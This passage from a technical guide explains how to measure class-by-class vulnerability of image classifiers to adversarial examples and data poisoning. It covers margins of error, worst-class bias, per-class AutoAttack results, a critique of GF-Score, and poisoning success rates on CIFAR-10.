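If a class has robust accuracy $p$ and the tester attacks $n$ of its images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest at $p$ = 50%. The table shows it for three standard test sets. The fourth column gives the true difference between two classes that a single planned comparison would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

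| Test set | Images per class | Margin near 50% | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 6.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ±9.8 points | 20 points |
| ImageNet | 50 | ±13.9 points | 28 points |

A certified score, which comes from a mathematical guarantee instead of an attack, also has sampling error. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) derives a bound of 0.069 on this error for one such score, which ranges from 0 to about 1.25. The bound holds for all ten classes at once with 1,000 images per class.

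Researchers often use far fewer images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) measured robust accuracy on only 512 randomly chosen images because AutoAttack was so slow against the proposed defence. For other defences, most results on this subset differed from the full RobustBench results by less than 1.5 points, so the researchers concluded that the subset was good enough. It was large enough to estimate overall accuracy, but it contains only about 51 images per CIFAR-10 class, which gives each class's accuracy a margin of error of almost 14 points.

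The simple formula is unreliable for success rates near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails on all 100 images of a class, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, although the true success rate could be as high as 3.6%. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem.

### Why the worst class looks worse than it is

Suppose that 100 classes all have a true robust accuracy of exactly 50%, and a tester attacks 100 images from each. Some classes will score above 50% by chance and others below, and the lowest score will be about 37.5% on average. With 1,000 classes and 50 images each, as in ImageNet, it will be about 27%. A tester could then report a worst class 23 points below the average even though the classes don't differ. With ten classes and 1,000 images each, as in CIFAR-10, the lowest score will average 47.6%, so the problem is much smaller.

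Unequal class sizes make this worse. In GTSRB, the scores of the smallest classes vary the most by chance, so these classes are more likely to end up at the top or bottom of the table.

Measures of the spread between classes have the same bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied how model accuracy differs between groups of people, and the statistics are the same for classes. They examined six common measures, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the variance across groups, and all six overstated the true differences. For the variance there is a simple correction, which subtracts the part due to sampling:

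$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (a_k - \bar{a})^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is the observed accuracy of class $k$ and $\bar{a}$ is the average over classes. If 100 classes with 100 images each have accuracies near 50% with a standard deviation of 7 points, the observed variance is 49, of which sampling accounts for about 25. The true standard deviation between classes is therefore about 4.9 points.

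The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, doesn't solve the problem by itself because resampling adds noise to scores that are already noisy. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with the same true accuracy in every group, and computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. None of the 1,000 intervals contained the true value of zero, even with the correction above. After a second correction for the noise that resampling adds, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

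The most direct way to correct a biased minimum is to split the test images. The tester finds the worst class on one half and measures its robust accuracy on the other, so the chance variation that influenced the selection does not bias the score. Using 500 images instead of 1,000 widens the margin of error from 3.1 to 4.4 points. The estimate is unbiased for the selected class, but that class may not be the true worst one, so on average the estimate is slightly higher than the true minimum.

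Before ranking classes at all, the tester should check whether the scores differ by more than chance would produce. A chi-squared test does this by adding up the squared deviations from the overall robust accuracy $p$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{n_k (a_k - p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

If all K classes are equally robust, the total will be about K−1 on average. It has a 5% chance of exceeding 16.9 with ten classes, and a 5% chance of exceeding 123 with 100 classes.

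If the test finds a difference, the next step is to find which classes differ. Testing every pair of classes at the 5% level will produce many false alarms. With 100 equally robust classes, about 250 of the 4,950 comparisons would look significant. Holm's method limits false alarms by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Making fewer comparisons in the first place is usually better, for instance by comparing each class only with the average of the others.

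Finally, the tester can train several models with different random seeds and report how often each class comes last. If cat comes last in nine models out of ten, its weakness is probably not due to chance in a single training run. The other remedies are still needed because all ten models are normally tested on the same images, and a class with unusually hard test images could come last every time.

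### Retrained models as replicates

The test images are a sufficient sample if the conclusion concerns one finished model. But a poisoning test is usually meant to show what will happen when somebody trains on the poisoned data. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so the same poisoned dataset can produce one model that fails badly and another that is barely affected. Each retrained model therefore counts as one replicate, and testing a single model on more images doesn't add replicates.

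Suppose an attacker relabels some cats as dogs in the training data. A tester trains five models on the poisoned data and measures each model's attack success rate on 1,000 test cats. The rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 6 points between models. The margin of error calculated from the five models is ±7.4 points, but it appears to be only ±1.4 points if the tester treats the 5,000 results as independent.

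Attacks on single test images need even more training, because each image and target class requires its own poisoned dataset. Xu and colleagues retrained eight times per attack, so every measured success rate is a multiple of 12.5%. In their first experiment, 58.67% of 900 attacks on airplane images succeeded all eight times, and they call these images very easy to poison. But an attack with a true success rate of 63% would succeed eight times in a row with probability $0.63^8$, or about 2.5%, so eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 100%.

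To estimate a class's average attack success rate, it is better to attack more images than to repeat attacks on the same ones. For airplanes and their hardest target class, Xu and colleagues report an average success rate of 57%, with a standard deviation of 42 points between images. With those figures, about 100 images with eight retrainings each would give a margin of error of ±8.2 points, while the same 800 training runs spread over 800 images would give ±3.4 points. The advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary images, because Xu and colleagues deliberately chose the images that were easiest and hardest to classify. For the same reason, the 57% isn't an estimate for airplanes in general.

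Small samples are common in poisoning research because the experiments require so much training. The two papers that introduced feature collision and convex polytope used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, and Schwarzschild and colleagues describe their 100 trials as a compromise. Xu and colleagues' main experiment took 72,000 runs.

### A test plan for a ten-class model

The plan below is for the owner of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier who wants to know whether some classes need extra protection. It includes an adversarial test of the finished model and a poisoning test of how the training procedure responds to wrong labels.

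| Choice | Adversarial test | Poisoning test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | White-box, untargeted | Relabels images of one class as another, without control over training |
| Unit of analysis | 10 source classes | 90 ordered pairs, averaged by source class |
| Main measure | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Share of source-class images given the target label, minus that share in clean models |
| Budget | 8/255, plus a full curve from a minimum-norm attack | 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the source class in a pilot, then one of these |
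| Test images | 1,000 per class, split into two halves | All 1,000 of the source class, for every model |
| Models | The finished model, plus four with other seeds | 10 clean and 370 poisoned |

In the adversarial test, the tester applies the chi-squared test to the first half of the images and notes which class scores lowest. The tester then uses the second half for a single planned comparison between that class and the other nine combined. When scores are near 50%, this comparison would detect a true difference of 6.6 points four times out of five. If the tester finds no difference, the report should give the 6.6-point figure instead of claiming that the classes are equally robust. The tester can use the four extra models to check whether the same class comes last after retraining.

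The poisoning test begins with a pilot, in which the tester trains two models for each combination of five random class pairs and four budgets, or 40 models in all. The budgets range from 250 to 2,000 relabelled images, or 0.5% to 4% of the training set. The tester picks the budget that keeps success rates furthest from 0% and 100%, then uses it to train three models for each of the 90 class pairs, or 270 in all. Every run uses a new seed and a new random choice of images to relabel.

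If success rates for models of the same pair have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average for each source class, taken over 27 models, has a margin of about ±2.4 points. Each individual pair has only three models and a margin of about ±15 points, which is too wide to establish which pair is most vulnerable. The tester therefore uses the remaining 60 runs to train ten new models for each of the three pairs with the highest success rates and, for comparison, ten for each of three random pairs. This reduces the margin for each of these pairs to about ±4.3 points. The pilot gives a first estimate of the standard deviation, and if it is much larger than 6 points, the plan needs more models.

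Xu and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 experiments with training from scratch took up to 1 hour and 40 minutes on one graphics processor. If every run took that long, the poisoning test's 380 models would take about 630 processor-hours.

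## Measuring vulnerability to adversarial examples class by class

To measure robustness class by class, the tester runs a standard strong attack on the whole test set and sorts the results by true class, which adds almost no work. Interpreting the results is harder. A class may have low accuracy under attack because attacks work unusually well on it, or only because the model was already bad at recognising it. High accuracy may mean that the attack missed the weakness.

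### From attacked images to class scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on every unaltered test image and save the label it gives.
2. Attack every image that the model classified correctly, and save the label it gives to the attacked version. Images that it already got wrong count as failures.
3. For each true class, compute the accuracy on unaltered images (the clean accuracy) and the robust accuracy.
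4. Build one confusion matrix from the unaltered images and another from the attacked ones.

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) published one row of each matrix, for the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They trained the network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version.

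| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Deer | Bird | Horse | Any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered cats | 710 | 88 | 64 | 38 | 43 | 15 | 42 |
| Attacked cats | 262 | 254 | 139 | 113 | 82 | 53 | 97 |

Under attack, the network labels almost as many cats "dog" as "cat". It labels only 97 cats as vehicles, but an attack aimed at "truck" might have succeeded on many of the cats labeled "dog", because an untargeted attack tends to end at whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. With AutoAttack, the matrix also depends on the order of the four attacks, because each one runs only on the images whose labels the earlier ones failed to change. A tester who cares about a particular pair of classes therefore needs a targeted attack.

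Clean accuracy belongs next to robust accuracy because robust accuracy combines two kinds of failure. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, separate them (this is a different Xu from the one behind the 2026 poisoning experiments). If $a_k$ is the clean accuracy of class $k$ and $\rho_k$ its robust accuracy, then

$$\underbrace{1-\rho_k}_{\text{robust error}} \;=\; \underbrace{1-a_k}_{\text{standard error}} \;+\; \underbrace{a_k-\rho_k}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

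The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly until the attack changes them. The table below gives results for four CIFAR-10 classes, converted from the errors that Xu and colleagues report for a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. They attacked it using PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The last column is the robust accuracy divided by the clean accuracy after adversarial training.

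| Class | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 47.9 points | 27% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 39.5 points | 46% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 34.4 points | 63% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 28.2 points | 70% |

The robust accuracy of cats is 48.4 points below that of cars, but 28.7 of those points are there before anyone attacks. Cats aren't even the class that loses most to the attack. The largest boundary error in any class was 55.9 points, so some other class fell further from a better start. (The cat figures differ by up to two points between the paper's text and tables, too little to affect this.)

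Robust accuracy is the right column for the owner of a deployed model, since a misread stop sign is equally dangerous whether or not the model would have misread it without an attack. Boundary error and the share of surviving images are more useful for finding which classes attacks harm most. These two measures can rank classes differently, because a class with 65% clean accuracy can't lose more than 65 points.

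### The first class-by-class studies

Before 2020, work on adversarial training mostly reported averages across classes. In 2020 and 2021, several teams independently measured each class and found large differences in vulnerability, even in datasets with the same number of training images per class.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, tested whether the same classes are weak in different networks. They wrote down their protocol before running the experiments, except for a preliminary test on CIFAR-10. For each network they computed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average, then compared these profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two profiles with the same shape and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between architectures was always above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. When they changed the optimiser,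 the learning rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), similarities stayed above 0.97. On MNIST, the similarity between two small networks was only 0.64, probably because both make so few errors that chance strongly affects their profiles.

Most of these comparisons use clean accuracy, so they are good evidence that networks do worst on the same classes, but only indirect evidence about which classes are easiest to attack. Benz and colleagues also found wider gaps between classes in adversarially trained networks than in normally trained ones.

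Xu and colleagues found the same effect. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points on cats but only 4.3 on cars, so the gap between them grew from 9.5 points to 28.7. PGD fooled the normally trained network on every image of every class, so its robust accuracy did not differ between classes. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 53.6% on average and 26.3% on the worst class. Xu and colleagues saw similar differences with a larger network, with $\ell_2$ attacks, and with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

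Tian and colleagues ran the broadest study, adversarially training networks on six datasets. The gap between the best and worst class was smallest on MNIST, at about 6 points. On SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (another ten-class set of photographs), the largest gaps were 40 to 50 points. On ImageNet the gap reached 80 points, although they plotted only 12 randomly chosen classes. They also tested four defences on CIFAR-10 against five attacks each, and cat had the lowest robust accuracy and automobile the highest in all 20 combinations.

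### When a weak attack makes a class look safe

Weak and strong attacks may identify the same worst class but give different results for the other classes. Hypersphere embedding, one of the four defences that Tian and colleagues tested, held up well against ordinary PGD. They then attacked it with Temperature-PGD, a small modification that multiplies the network's scores by 50 before the softmax when computing the gradient.

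| Class | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, Temperature-PGD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 47.9% | 23.0% | −24.9 points |
| Cat | 34.5% | 17.6% | −16.9 |
| Bird | 41.0% | 33.3% | −7.7 |
| Horse | 70.5% | 66.9% | −3.6 |
| All ten classes | 60.7% | 50.4% | −10.3 |

PGD failed on about a quarter of all the deer images, so a tester who relied on it alone would have mistakenly concluded that deer are clearly safer than birds.

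The reason lies in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. With $z_k$ for the score of class $k$ and $p_k$ for its softmax value, the formula that Croce and Hein give simplifies to

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

A step along this gradient lowers the score of the correct class $y$ and raises the scores of the wrong classes, each in proportion to its softmax value. If those values are nearly equal, the attack is spread across nine wrong classes, although it succeeds as soon as one of them outscores $y$. For example, if two wrong classes have scores of 0.4 and 0.1, softmax weights them 57 to 43. Multiplying the scores by 50 raises that ratio to about three million to one, which concentrates the attack on the higher-scoring class. The multiplication also shrinks the gradient, but PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so this doesn't matter unless the gradient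 rounds to zero.

Tian and colleagues found that softmax values were most even for deer and second most even for cats. Plain PGD was therefore weakest on two of the classes that needed the most careful testing. The effect of the modified attack also depends on the defence. On the network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, whose softmax values are much less even, the attack lowered overall robust accuracy by only 0.3 points and robust accuracy on deer by 2.8.

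Testers often run a gradient-free attack to check whether misleading gradients have inflated a score. Here that check would have been falsely reassuring, because a query-based attack, which uses only the network's outputs, left 65.4% of the deer correctly classified, more than PGD did. If a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient attack on some class, something is wrong with the gradient attack, but if it does worse, that is little evidence that the gradient attack is working properly.

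AutoAttack protects against these failures better than PGD, because rescaling the scores doesn't affect its second component. But that component targets only nine wrong classes. This covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10 but only a small part of the 999 in ImageNet, so the search is less complete for an ImageNet class with many close neighbours. AutoAttack also isn't always the strongest attack on a given network. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network with 48.18% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 47.49% under an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the correct class's score with the highest wrong one.

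The safest approach is to add other attacks to AutoAttack and measure how much each one lowers each class's accuracy. If the last attack still lowers one class's accuracy by several points but barely changes the others, that class needs more testing before its score is reliable.

### Per-class results under AutoAttack

Many recent papers run AutoAttack on every model but publish only the average across classes. According to Bunzel, RobustBench records each model's clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy, architecture, publication details and use of extra training data, none of which shows its accuracy on each class. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison averages 75.28%. In principle, it could score zero on one class if it averaged just 83.6% on the other nine.

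Published ImageNet evaluations often can't be broken down by class. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports AutoAttack results for a range of RobustBench models, but on only 1,000 validation images, or about one per class. Its results also show that switching from PGD to AutoAttack can reverse a ranking. One model led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under 100-step PGD, but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. The order of two classes with similar scores could reverse in the same way.

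Zhao and colleagues report results for the weakest class in small networks. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. In RSLAD and AdaAD, the small network learns to imitate a larger robust one.

| Training method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.57% | 86.3% | 0% | 0% |
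| Adversarial training | 84.03% | 63.9% | 46.44% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 81.45% | 67.6% | 48.17% | 25.9% |
| RSLAD | 82.94% | 66.3% | 51.25% | 25.5% |
| AdaAD | 84.73% | 68.1% | 50.91% | 24.7% |

The worst class's robust accuracy is only a third to just over half of the average. Methods designed to protect weak classes narrow the gap, but in the same experiments none raised worst-class accuracy above 31.0%. For all four robust networks in the table, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered worst-class accuracy more than average accuracy. With standard adversarial training, the average fell by 2.9 points and the worst class by 4.2.

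Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on the weakest tenth of the classes instead of on the single weakest class. A ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training averages 21.78% accuracy under AutoAttack across all classes, but 2.3% on the weakest tenth. The second figure is somewhat too low because the weakest classes were chosen and scored on the same images, but chance can't account for a difference this large.

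The paper doesn't say which class was worst in this comparison. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), which also tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reports that cat and deer are the most vulnerable classes. All these networks are far less robust than the leading models on RobustBench, and their class gaps may not carry over to those models. Anyone planning to use one of the leading models should run the attack on it and compute its class scores.

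The same applies to vision-language classifiers such as CLIP, which compare an image with a text description of each class and so can handle new classes without retraining. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that PGD with a limit of only 1/255 lowers CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, from 42.55% to 0.03%. A test-time defence raises it to 20.19%. All three figures are averages over the whole dataset.

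Readers should also check which attacks a vision-language paper ran. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 68.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on a dataset of pet breeds, but its version of AutoAttack includes only the two PGD variants and omits FAB and Square Attack.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) comes closer to a class-level analysis by distinguishing base classes, such as kit fox, from the broader superclasses that contain them. The distinction is useful when confusing two foxes does little harm. An evaluation also needs to report its list of classes. Adding a class description to the list gives the attacker another wrong answer to target, so the true robust accuracy of the existing classes can fall but never rise.

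### Four ways to summarise the differences

With ten classes a paper can print every score. With 1,000 it needs a summary, and four are common:

$$\text{worst class} = \min_k \rho_k \qquad\qquad \text{range} = \max_k \rho_k - \min_k \rho_k$$

$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\rho_k-\bar\rho)^2} \qquad\qquad \text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j|\rho_i-\rho_j|}{2K^2\bar\rho}$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average over classes. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all classes are equally robust and approaches 1 when one class out of very many has all the robustness.

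Tian and colleagues give these CIFAR-10 scores under PGD for the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues and for TRADES:

| Class | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% |
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% |
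| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% |

For the first network, the worst class is cat at 25.3%, and the range is 71.6 − 25.3 = 46.3 points. The average is 52.19%. The squared deviations from the average add up to 2,243.7, so the standard deviation is √(2,243.7 / 10) = 15.0 points. The absolute differences over all 100 ordered pairs of classes (including each class with itself) add up to 1,655, so the Gini coefficient is 1,655 / (2 × 100 × 52.19) = 0.159. Sampling error contributes only about 1% of the variance because each class has 1,000 images.

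| Measure | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| Worst class | 25.3% | 29.4% |
| Range | 46.3 points | 51.2 points |
| Standard deviation | 15.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Gini coefficient | 0.159 | 0.161 |

The TRADES network is better in eight of the ten classes, including the worst one, but its range and standard deviation are larger because automobiles and ships gained more than cats. The Gini coefficients are nearly equal. An attacker who can choose the class is less successful against the TRADES network, so a defender who picked the network with the smaller range would get the worse one.

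The range depends on just two classes and tends to grow with the number of classes. The standard deviation uses all of them but doesn't distinguish one very weak class from several slightly weak ones. The Gini coefficient is relative to the average, as is the normalised standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the average) that Zhao and colleagues report. Relative measures allow a fairer comparison between models with very different averages, but they can improve when a model gets better at classes that matter little. The worst-class score is the only one of the four that relates directly to attacker-chosen risk, so the others are best reported only alongside it.

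### GF-Score

Strong attacks are slow, and Shah and colleagues designed GF-Score to measure class differences without any. It splits an existing measure, the GREAT Score, into one score per class. Li, Chen and Ho introduced the GREAT Score in 2024, and it uses images from a generative model, a network that produces new images similar to those in a dataset. The tester feeds each image to the classifier, converts the classifier's scores into values between 0 and 1 with softmax or a similar function, and computes

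$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\left\{p_y - \max_{j\neq y}p_j,\; 0\right\}$$

For a correctly classified image, $g(x)$ is the classifier's value for the correct class minus its highest value for any other class, multiplied by about 1.25. An image with a value of 0.66 for the correct class "cat" and 0.24 for "dog", the next highest, scores 0.53. A misclassified image scores 0. Shah and colleagues treat $g(x)$ as a certified lower bound on the $\ell_2$ change needed to alter the label, which would mean that no attack on the cat image could succeed with a change smaller than 0.53. A class's score is the average of $g(x)$ over its images. The average of the class scores, weighted by the number of images in each class, equals the GREAT Score exactly.

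GF-Score then reports the range, the Gini coefficient, the worst-class score, and a penalised score that subtracts half the range from the average. It needs only one pass through the classifier per image. Shah and colleagues cite the original GREAT Score as about 2,000 times faster than running attacks.

Shah and colleagues applied GF-Score to 22 models from RobustBench, 17 trained on CIFAR-10 to resist $\ell_2$ attacks and five trained on ImageNet to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dog in the other four. The four weakest classes in all 17 were cat, dog, deer and bird. The same four came last in 19 of the 20 combinations of defence and attack that Tian and colleagues tested, which suggests that GF-Score can identify the classes that most need testing with an actual attack. But several of the 17 models come from the same research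 groups, so their results aren't independent. Shah and colleagues also compared their scores with attack results only for whole models, not for individual classes.

"Certified" is too strong a word, because a margin at one point doesn't limit how fast the classifier's scores change nearby and so can't guarantee any distance by itself. Dividing all the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax doesn't change any label, so it can't move an image closer to or further from the nearest wrong answer. Yet with $T$ close to zero, every correctly classified image gets a margin of almost 1 and a "certified" distance of about 1.25, even images on which AutoAttack succeeds within the RobustBench limit of 0.5. The score is better understood as a measure of confidence that tends to go along with robustness.

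Shah and colleagues choose $T$ so that the ranking of the models matches their ranking by clean accuracy as closely as possible. On CIFAR-10, this raises the rank correlation with RobustBench from 0.662 to 0.871, where 1 is perfect agreement. On ImageNet, it rises from 0.9 to 1, but only five models were ranked, and the only change was that two with scores of 0.444 and 0.446 swapped places. The procedure relies on more robust models also having higher clean accuracy, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge may not hold across very different architectures.

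The method also assumes that the generative model reproduces the real data well, and for class scores this must hold for each class separately. If the generator produces realistic images of trucks but indistinct images of cats, cats will appear vulnerable, and an overall check of image quality might not reveal the problem.

In two of the ImageNet models, the weakest class scored 0.000. Shah and colleagues present this as a class without certified robustness, but the formula suggests a simpler explanation. An image contributes nothing only if the classifier gets it wrong or narrowly right without any attack, so a class average of zero means that the model hardly recognises the class or that the images of it were poor. The other three models are barely different, with weakest-class scores of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.009. Listing each class's clean accuracy beside its score would have made this clear.

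With ten classes of 1,000 images each, Shah and colleagues' bound on the error of a class score is 0.069. The bound on the error of the range, the highest class score minus the lowest, is twice that, or about 0.137. Three of the 17 CIFAR-10 models have smaller ranges (0.111, 0.121 and 0.127), so the bound doesn't rule out that all classes are equally vulnerable in those models.

The differences in those models are still almost certainly real. The bound is very cautious because it holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.25, even the most variable. The model with the range of 0.111 has an average score of only 0.105, and scores with such a low average can't vary that much. If all its classes were equally vulnerable, the standard error of a class score would be at most 0.011, and chance would produce a range of about 0.03. For ImageNet, with 50 images per class, the paper gives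 a bound of about 0.35, but its formula yields 0.41 for a class score and 0.82 for the range. The observed ranges of 1.13 to 1.23 exceed even 0.82, but they are so close to the maximum of 1.25 that the range hardly distinguishes between the models.

**Are more robust models less equal?** Shah and colleagues conclude that they are, because the range rises with the overall score. In their CIFAR-10 table the rank correlation between the two is 0.90. But the Gini coefficients in the same table fall as the overall score rises, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The five ImageNet models show the same opposite trends. The models that Shah and colleagues single out as the most and least equal show why:

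| | Wu2020 ("most fair") | Augustin2020 ("most disparate") |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on RobustBench | 73.66% | 72.91% |
| Overall GREAT Score | 0.105 | 0.488 |
| Weakest class | 0.047 (dog) | 0.218 (cat) |
| Strongest class | 0.158 (horse and truck) | 0.652 (automobile) |
| Range | 0.111 | 0.435 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.194 | 0.142 |

The weakest class of the "most disparate" model is safer by this score than the strongest class of the "most fair" one. A model whose scores are all close to zero can't have a large range. The two models are almost equally robust under AutoAttack, so the nearly fivefold difference in their GREAT Scores, and hence the difference in their ranges, mostly reflects how confident they are.

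Attack results don't support a general conflict between robustness and equality either. Multiplying the averages that Zhao and colleagues report under AutoAttack by their normalised standard deviations gives the ordinary standard deviation between classes, which falls from 17.9 to 15.6 points across the four robust ResNet-18 networks in the table above as average robust accuracy rises from 46.4% to 51.3%. The more robust of these networks were more equal in both absolute and relative terms, but four small networks are too few to establish a trend.

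## Measuring vulnerability to poisoning class by class

A tester can measure adversarial robustness in every class by attacking one trained model. Poisoning happens during training, so a poisoning test requires training new models, often a separate set for each pair of source and target classes. Published results therefore tend to cover only a few classes or pairs, and are hard to compare because researchers used different attacks and poison budgets.

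### A table of success rates

A full test produces a table with a row for each source class and a column for each target class. It has five steps:

1. Train several clean models with different seeds, and save the label that each one gives to every test image. For a backdoor, also save the labels they give after the trigger is added.
2. Choose the pairs of source and target class, and a poison budget at which the attack neither always succeeds nor always fails.
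3. Poison the training data for one pair and train several models on it, each with a new seed.
4. Exclude the source-class images that the clean models already give the target label.
5. Compute the share of the remaining images that the poisoned models give the target label, and enter it in the table.

For source class $j$ and target class $k$, the entry is

$$s_{jk} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{|I_{jk}|}\sum_{x\in I_{jk}}\mathbb{1}\left[f_r(x)=k\right]$$

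Here $R$ is the number of poisoned models, $f_r(x)$ is the label that model $r$ gives to image $x$, and $I_{jk}$ is the set of images left after step 4. For a backdoor, $x$ includes the trigger. The average of a row shows how easily an attacker can get images of that class misclassified, and the average of a column shows how easily an attacker can get images of other classes misclassified as that class.

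Without step 4, pairs that the model already confuses look easy to poison. The clean model of Tolpegin and colleagues already labelled 200 of the 1,000 dogs as cats, so an attack with no effect would still score 20% on that pair. A tester can instead subtract the clean rate, as in the test plan for flipped labels above. Excluding images measures something slightly different, because it removes the dogs that look most like cats. The table should therefore give the number of excluded images for each pair.

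One clean model may not be enough for this step. In their 2026 poisoning study, Xu and colleagues used 1,000 test images and nine target classes, and excluded 1,135 combinations of an image and a target class. A single model gives each image one label, so it could have ruled out at most 1,000 combinations. The researchers must have used several clean models, which disagreed about some of the images.

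The amount of training depends on the attack:

- An attack on a single test image needs a new poisoned dataset for every image and every target class.
- Flipping labels needs one poisoned dataset per pair, and the tester can use all the test images of the source class.
- A backdoor that works on any input needs only one poisoned dataset per target class, because the tester can add the trigger to test images from all the other classes and fill a whole column.

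For CIFAR-10, the backdoor test requires ten poisoned datasets and the label-flipping test requires 90, and the model must be retrained several times on each dataset. This is one reason backdoor studies mostly compare target classes.

### Attacks on single images

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, in a paper first released in 2025 and revised in September 2026. They used an attack called gradient matching, which makes faint changes to training images but leaves their labels correct. The attacker chooses the changes so that training on these images moves the network's weights in the same direction as training on the test image with the wrong label would. The attacker does not alter the test image. The poison budget was 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images, which equals 10% of the size of one class.

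The 900 attacks on airplanes mentioned earlier came first, and paired each of the first 100 airplane images in the test set with all nine target classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but individual attacks varied widely. 58.67% of them succeeded in all eight retrainings, while 17.44% succeeded in at most three. Someone who attacked a few random airplanes could easily get a success rate far from the average.

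The main experiment covered all ten source classes. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly during training. From each class, they took the 50 images classified correctly most often and the 50 classified correctly least often. They attacked each of these 1,000 images with each of the nine target classes and again trained eight models per attack, for a total of 72,000 training runs. The table shows the average success rates for the hardest and easiest target class of each source class, after the exclusions.

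| Source class | Hardest target class | Easiest target class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 92% | 99% | 7 points |
| Dog | 91% | 98% | 7 |
| Deer | 86% | 99% | 13 |
| Frog | 83% | 98% | 15 |
| Car | 83% | 90% | 7 |
| Truck | 80% | 95% | 15 |
| Horse | 69% | 87% | 18 |
| Ship | 67% | 93% | 26 |
| Bird | 60% | 84% | 24 |
| Plane | 57% | 74% | 17 |

Among these images, cats are easier to poison than planes whichever target classes the attacker chooses. Poisoning succeeds for 92% of cats with their hardest target class, but for only 74% of planes with their easiest. Sampling error can't explain this difference, since each average covers roughly 90 images after the exclusions. With the hardest target class for each, the margin of error is about ±9 points for planes and ±4 points for cats.

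The differences in the last column are less certain, because the highest and lowest of nine averages would differ even if all the target classes were equally easy. For cars, chance would produce a difference of about 8 points if the researchers had drawn new images for each target class. They used the same images for all nine, so the chance difference is probably smaller, but the observed 7 points is still weak evidence that the choice of target class matters for cars. The 26-point difference for ships is far too large to be due to chance.

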